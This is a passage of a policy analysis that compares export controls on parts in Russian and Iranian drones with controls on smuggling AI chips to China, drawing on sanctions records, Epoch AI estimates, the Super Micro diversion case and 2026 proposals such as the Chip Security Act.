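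BIS also needs the host government's cooperation to carry out checks. China allowed none for more than two years before October 2022. BIS then threatened to restrict companies it could not inspect, and by April 2024 it had completed more than 130 checks in China. This is one of the clearer successes in the record, though checking known companies does little about newly opened front companies.

### What governments did and what changed

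By December 2022 the White House had set up a task force from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Justice, State and Treasury to find out how American parts were getting into the drones. The February 2023 BIS rule on EAR99 electronics for Iran covered traders who knew only that the chips were going there, but it did not help with distributors who had no idea Iran was involved.

The Treasury announced nine rounds of sanctions against Iran's drone programme between September 2022 and September 2023. BIS added more than 30 parties linked to Iranian procurement to its list of restricted companies in the year before Kurland's testimony. These measures rested on better information than earlier sanctions. Damien Spleeters of CAR said that before 2022 the United States had imposed sanctions without knowing which companies supplied which components, according to The Washington Institute's panel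 summary, *Iran's Military Drone Program*.

The response also included the Common High Priority List, whose February 2024 version has 50 customs codes in four tiers. CAR checked components from a Russian cruise missile, a North Korean ballistic missile and Shahed-136-pattern drones against the list, and found that less than 10% fell outside it.

So the list covers the right goods, but it is less clear whether it keeps them out of Russia. Hayes thought in 2025 that it was too early to judge. British authorities have used the list to ask exporters for proof of careful checks, under threat of prosecution for breaking sanctions. The list's main weakness is that many of the simpler goods on it come from countries that do not apply it.

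The controls reduced Russia's supply only briefly. *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls* (Feldstein and Brauer, 2024) describes a steep fall in Russian imports of transistors and microprocessors in 2022, followed by a recovery to pre-war levels. The trade had shifted to other routes, with more than three-quarters of sales to Russia going through an intermediary in China in the last quarter of 2022, compared with 22% the year before. The Emirates sent Russia fifteen times as many chips in 2022 as in 2021.

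Individual companies made the same switch. KB Navis, which makes satellite-navigation units for Russian missiles, had bought equipment through a European subsidiary. Those purchases stopped immediately after the invasion, and its trade with a company in China grew.

Miller found that the change left Russia paying almost double for some chips and its buyers constantly looking for new suppliers. There is no comparable figure for Iran. Valerie Lincy, who directs the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, told the Washington Institute's panel that controls had cost Iran's defence industry money and lengthened its development schedules. This was her informed judgement about decades of pressure, and it does not measure what happened after 2022.

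Meanwhile, both countries made more drones. Sales of Abedini's navigation system rose by more than 500% after Iran began supplying Russia, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Russia Taught Iran to Use Dual Goods to Produce Weapons*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* reported that Alabuga was to complete its planned 6,000 drones by September 2025. Washington had not yet sanctioned the company at the time of that report. Hayes cites an estimate that the plant built at least 4,700 drones in the first eight months of 2024, or about 590 a month. Bermudez and colleagues cite a recent figure of more than 5,500 a month, about nine times that rate.

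### What counts as failure

If the controls were meant to keep Western parts out of the drones, they failed. The parts kept arriving, including some made years after the rules tightened.

Allen thinks this is the wrong test, and that controls succeed if they make the parts harder and more expensive to get. He told CNN that chips, like diamonds, appeal to smugglers because they are small, light and valuable, and that no government will stop every sale. He called enforcement a game of whack-a-mole that the US government needs to become very good at.

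This is a fairer standard, since hardly any law stops all smuggling. But it is easy to meet, because almost any restriction raises someone's costs. The extra cost matters only if it leads to fewer or worse drones. Doubling the price of a chip that costs a few dollars makes little difference to a drone that costs at least $20,000. The date codes on the Chinese converter and the Vishay diode don't suggest long delays either.

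Russia might have built even more drones without the controls, but the rise in output makes it hard to believe that the controls reduced the number by much. On the evidence so far, they made some parts more expensive for Russia, and probably for Iran, without seriously limiting how many drones either could build.

The controls may do more to limit the drones' quality. Lincy recommends concentrating on high-end items that would improve Iran's drones, such as satellite data links, better sensors and more advanced engines, and accepting that cheap electronics are hard to stop. Russia's recent additions of cameras, radio links and jet engines show that limiting quality would also be hard.

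Feldstein and Brauer doubt that better enforcement can change much. They see the spread of cheap electronics, global supply chains and countries that trade with both sides as lasting features of the world economy rather than loopholes. Miller is more hopeful. He argues that Chinese companies often comply when they face American punishment, and he wants new sanctions every month or two and penalties for careless distributors. CAR's finding about the handful of large distributors lends Miller some support, if those companies do enough business in the West to fear a fine.

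Hayes proposes a new end-use control that would cover both listed and unlisted goods. It would apply when an exporter knew of a forbidden use, had been told of one or had *reason to suspect* one. It would begin with drone parts and add to the existing rules. He thinks Britain could adopt it fairly easily but the EU would find it harder.

The words "reason to suspect" would make it riskier for a distributor not to ask questions. They would probably not have stopped the Japanese batch in 2017, when there was little to suspect. After the same model turned up in Houthi drones, a similar order through Hong Kong would have been much harder to defend. The proposal would have done nothing about Himark, which knew its customer and traded from a territory unlikely to adopt such a rule. Hayes accepts this limit and calls the production of components outside the participating countries "a significant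 and growing problem".

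## How far the comparison with AI chip smuggling holds

Allen compared chips with diamonds when he was talking about the parts in a single Shahed. The comparison fits AI chips better, because one AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, while a voltage regulator is small and light but costs very little.

Allen linked the two problems more directly in a 2024 CSIS commentary, *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*. It starts from Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and the first US controls on AI chips that October. Allen complains that one underfunded agency, BIS, has to police exports to Russia and Iran as well as AI chips bound for China. The commentary doesn't mention the Shahed.

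Two other reports, a 2022 CSIS study that Allen co-wrote and a December 2024 report by a US Senate subcommittee, use the record of Russian weapons in general to argue for stronger enforcement. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who estimated AI chip smuggling for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), used evidence from the Chinese black market, not the drones. The point-by-point comparison below is therefore an inference from two separate records, not a finding by any of these analysts.

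### The rules on AI chips in December 2026

Unlike many of the chips in the drones, AI chips above a certain performance level are on an export control list. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send them to China, including Hong Kong, and it tightened the rule a year later. The requirement covers every customer in China, civilian or military, so prosecutors don't have to show that a seller knew the chips were meant for a weapon.

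Washington has since relaxed the policy for one powerful chip, Nvidia's H200. BIS has considered applications to sell it case by case since January 2026, and the government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips pass through the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan, so the arrangement includes a 25% tariff. Beijing then restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. In early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia has stopped shipping more. The arrangement never covered Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200.

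A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with two ways around the controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers diversion risks. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report those sales.

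The rule also restricts chip rental. Before the rule, Chinese companies were generally permitted to rent chips in foreign data centres, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. BIS now requires a licence if the seller knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

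An exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts weakened the embargo on Iran. Exporters can't use that exemption for AI chips, but the rule on renting chips depends on what the seller knows, as the catch-all rule for drone parts did.

### How many chips China obtained

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of the AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's.

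Epoch reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted or went missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected cases, assuming that about a quarter of diversion comes to light. The result was about 530,000.

For the other method, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese market by the number of chips each might handle in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave an estimate of about 700,000 chips.

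The detection rate is the weakest part of Epoch's estimate. Epoch drew on tax evasion and corporate fraud to set it, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. Epoch's 2024 total of 169,000 chips is close to Grunewald and Fist's total of about 140,000, but this agreement is less reassuring than it looks because Epoch borrowed much of its market method from them. Still, even the low end of Epoch's range for the total is large, and the known allegations alone nearly add up to it.

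### The Super Micro case

Half of that list comes from one case, in which US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with diverting servers full of Nvidia chips to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* doesn't name the servers' manufacturer, but AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) says it is widely believed to be Super Micro, a Californian company.

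Prosecutors allege that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the manufacturer, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order the servers in that company's name. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and on to the Southeast Asian company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The manufacturer's compliance staff received false documents naming the Southeast Asian company as the end user.

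The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth reached China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

In August 2025 the manufacturer audited a warehouse where some of the servers were supposed to be. The defendants had stocked it with non-working replicas. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras filmed a broker named Ting-Wei Sun and an associate using a hair dryer to peel off labels and serial-number stickers and putting them on the replicas and their boxes.

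Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). In March, the Justice Department described Chang as a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant. The plea is good evidence that the scheme existed, but no court has yet tested how much of the $2.5 billion went to China.

### What the two trades share

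Most of these steps have a counterpart in the drone case. The order came from a company outside the embargoed country, and an honest seller could have filled such an order from Malaysia or Singapore without a licence until November 2026. The named end user was false, as it may have been for the Japanese parts that went through Hong Kong in 2017. The goods crossed several borders and were repackaged on the way. The insider also has a counterpart in Sadeghi at Analog Devices, though Liaw was far more senior.

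The same agency, BIS, also has to police both trades. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million for all the goods it controls, according to CSIS. The servers in the Super Micro case alone cost more than twelve times that budget.

Resellers also matter in both trades. Epoch cites newspaper reports from 2024 of 70 to 100 sellers of banned AI chips in China, some handling a few dozen chips a month. Selling these chips is legal there, so Chinese police have no reason to shut the sellers down.

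### Where the comparison breaks down

**Price.** The two largest H100 cases on Epoch's list work out at about $25,000 per chip. A manufacturer can't afford to investigate an order for $200 of transistors, but a $120 million order is large enough to justify sending someone to look, as Nvidia does. Epoch describes an order of that size, arranged by a broker who called himself William, that triggered a compulsory visit by Nvidia staff to check the installation.

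Smuggled AI chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Miller found that Russia has paid a similar markup on some of its chips, but it adds only a few dollars to each chip. On William's order, a markup of that size would account for roughly $40 million to $60 million of the price.

**Suppliers and substitutes.** CAR found parts from more than 70 manufacturers in four Iranian drones. Allen estimates that American companies designed more than 90% of the AI chips in Chinese data centres in 2024. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the H200 for Nvidia. The US government therefore has far fewer companies to deal with for AI chips than for drone parts.

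Chinese AI chips are evidently not yet a full substitute for Nvidia's, whereas a drone builder can often replace a common American voltage regulator with a Chinese one at little cost. Beijing wouldn't hold back Nvidia's H200s if it thought Chinese companies could not manage without them. But those companies are short of computing power, and buyers were paying a premium for smuggled Nvidia hardware as recently as 2025.

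AI servers have serial numbers, which many drone parts lack, so a manufacturer can compare what it sold with what is still at the buyer's sites. Epoch's second-largest case rests on such a comparison. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia took inventory at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The gap doesn't prove that 50,000 chips went to China, and Epoch allows that none may have. Nobody could draw up such an inventory for transistors. But the stickers in the Super Micro case show that serial numbers help little if inspectors only read them off the box.

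A drone needs only one set of parts and no permanent site, while large AI models need thousands of chips working together in a building with a great deal of power, cooling and technical staff. These requirements make a false end user easier to expose. Prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company had nowhere to store or run most of what it was ordering, which a check before the first shipment could have revealed.

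Smuggled AI chips are harder to trace than the parts in Shahed drones. Russia fires the drones at Ukraine, where investigators can open them and read the date codes on the parts. Nobody outside China can open the servers in a Chinese data centre, and those servers may run for years without leaving any trace abroad. This is partly why Epoch's estimate is so wide. Chinese companies can also avoid smuggling by renting chips in another country, an option that drone makers don't have.

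Both trades involve Nvidia products, which can cause confusion. Ukrainian investigators have found the company's Jetson modules in Russian drones. These are small, low-power computers for robots and cameras, which a drone can use to recognise a target. A Jetson can't do the work of a data-centre chip such as the H100, and a drone needs only one. It is much closer to the other drone parts than to an H100 in price, availability and number of legitimate buyers. Finding a Jetson in a wreck is therefore evidence about the control of ordinary electronics, and we can learn little from it about whether AI chips are reaching China.

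### How much leakage each control can tolerate

A rough calculation shows how much these differences matter. Russia's Alabuga plant built at least 4,700 drones in the first eight months of 2024. At about 100 foreign parts per drone, it needed 470,000 parts. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, counted 1.15 trillion semiconductors sold worldwide in 2021, or roughly 770 billion in eight months. The drones therefore needed about one part for every 1.6 million semiconductors sold. To limit production by quantity alone, the controls would have had to let through an even smaller share.

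Suppose the United States wanted smuggled AI chips to make up no more than a tenth of China's computing power. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Smugglers could add about 130,000 before they passed the limit, which is around 0.6% of the world's stock.

On these assumptions, the AI chip control can leak about 10,000 times as much as the drone control and still work. But the 10% limit is arbitrary, and the drone figure treats all parts as equally easy to buy, although navigation modules are harder to get. The drone figure also uses an old production rate and a low count of parts. At 5,500 drones a month, with the 294 imported parts that Kyslytsia counted in the Alabuga version, the drones would need one part in about 60,000. The AI chip control could then still leak several hundred times as much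 as the drone control.

Epoch's median estimate is that about 3% of the world's stock of AI chips leaked, five times the limit in this example. So the controls missed a target that they could plausibly have met.

Partial success in enforcement also matters more for AI chips than for drone parts. If enforcement had stopped half of the smuggled chips, China would have had about 18% less computing power. The Alabuga factory could have cheaply reordered its drone parts if half of them had been intercepted.

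### Futile, underfunded or the wrong product

Feldstein and Brauer's doubts about enforcement support the view that export controls are futile for cheap drone parts. Those doubts apply poorly to AI chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers, so the drone case is weak evidence that controls on AI chips would also fail.

Allen draws the opposite lesson, that BIS needs more money, skilled staff, enforcement agents and better data analysis tools. He cites reporting by The Information, a technology news site, on at least eight AI chip-smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million. His argument is strong for AI chips, because a single intercepted scheme could be worth more than the agency's annual budget. It is weaker for drone parts, because even a much larger BIS could not track every reel of transistors.

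A third position is that the results of export controls depend on the product. Allen told USIP that chip-making machinery is easier to trace than chips, which supports this position. A rack of AI servers falls somewhere between the two in traceability. The evidence fits this position best, and the position would justify spending extra enforcement money on AI chips before ordinary electronics.

### Checking where the chips are

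The *Chip Security Act* would take advantage of AI chips' traceability by requiring a way to verify the location of advanced chips after export. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections of facilities, statements by the companies, and signals from the chips themselves. The choice of method matters because the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly prepared for an inspection with dummy servers and supplied false statements. Dummy servers could not have sent the signals used in the third method.

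The act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had just backed including it and two related bills in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott's approval was the last that supporters needed to include the bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), but Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

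One of the related bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. This advance notice would give lawmakers more control over legal sales, but it wouldn't stop smugglers, who don't apply for licences. The reports that BIS now requires on sales to American-owned data centres in the five added countries are more useful against smuggling, because they give inspectors a record to check later.

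The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked.

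Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia gave no start date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not which building it is in.

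The industry has a better case on cost. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of that is presumably the Chinese rental business that BIS meant to stop, so the figure overstates the harm to other customers.

Location checks can't replace the rental rule. If a Chinese company uses a chip in a Malaysian data centre all day, a location check will correctly show that the chip is in Malaysia. To find out who is using it, BIS would have to rely on what the data centre knows about its customers, and a Chinese company could hide behind a front company, just as Iran's buyers did.
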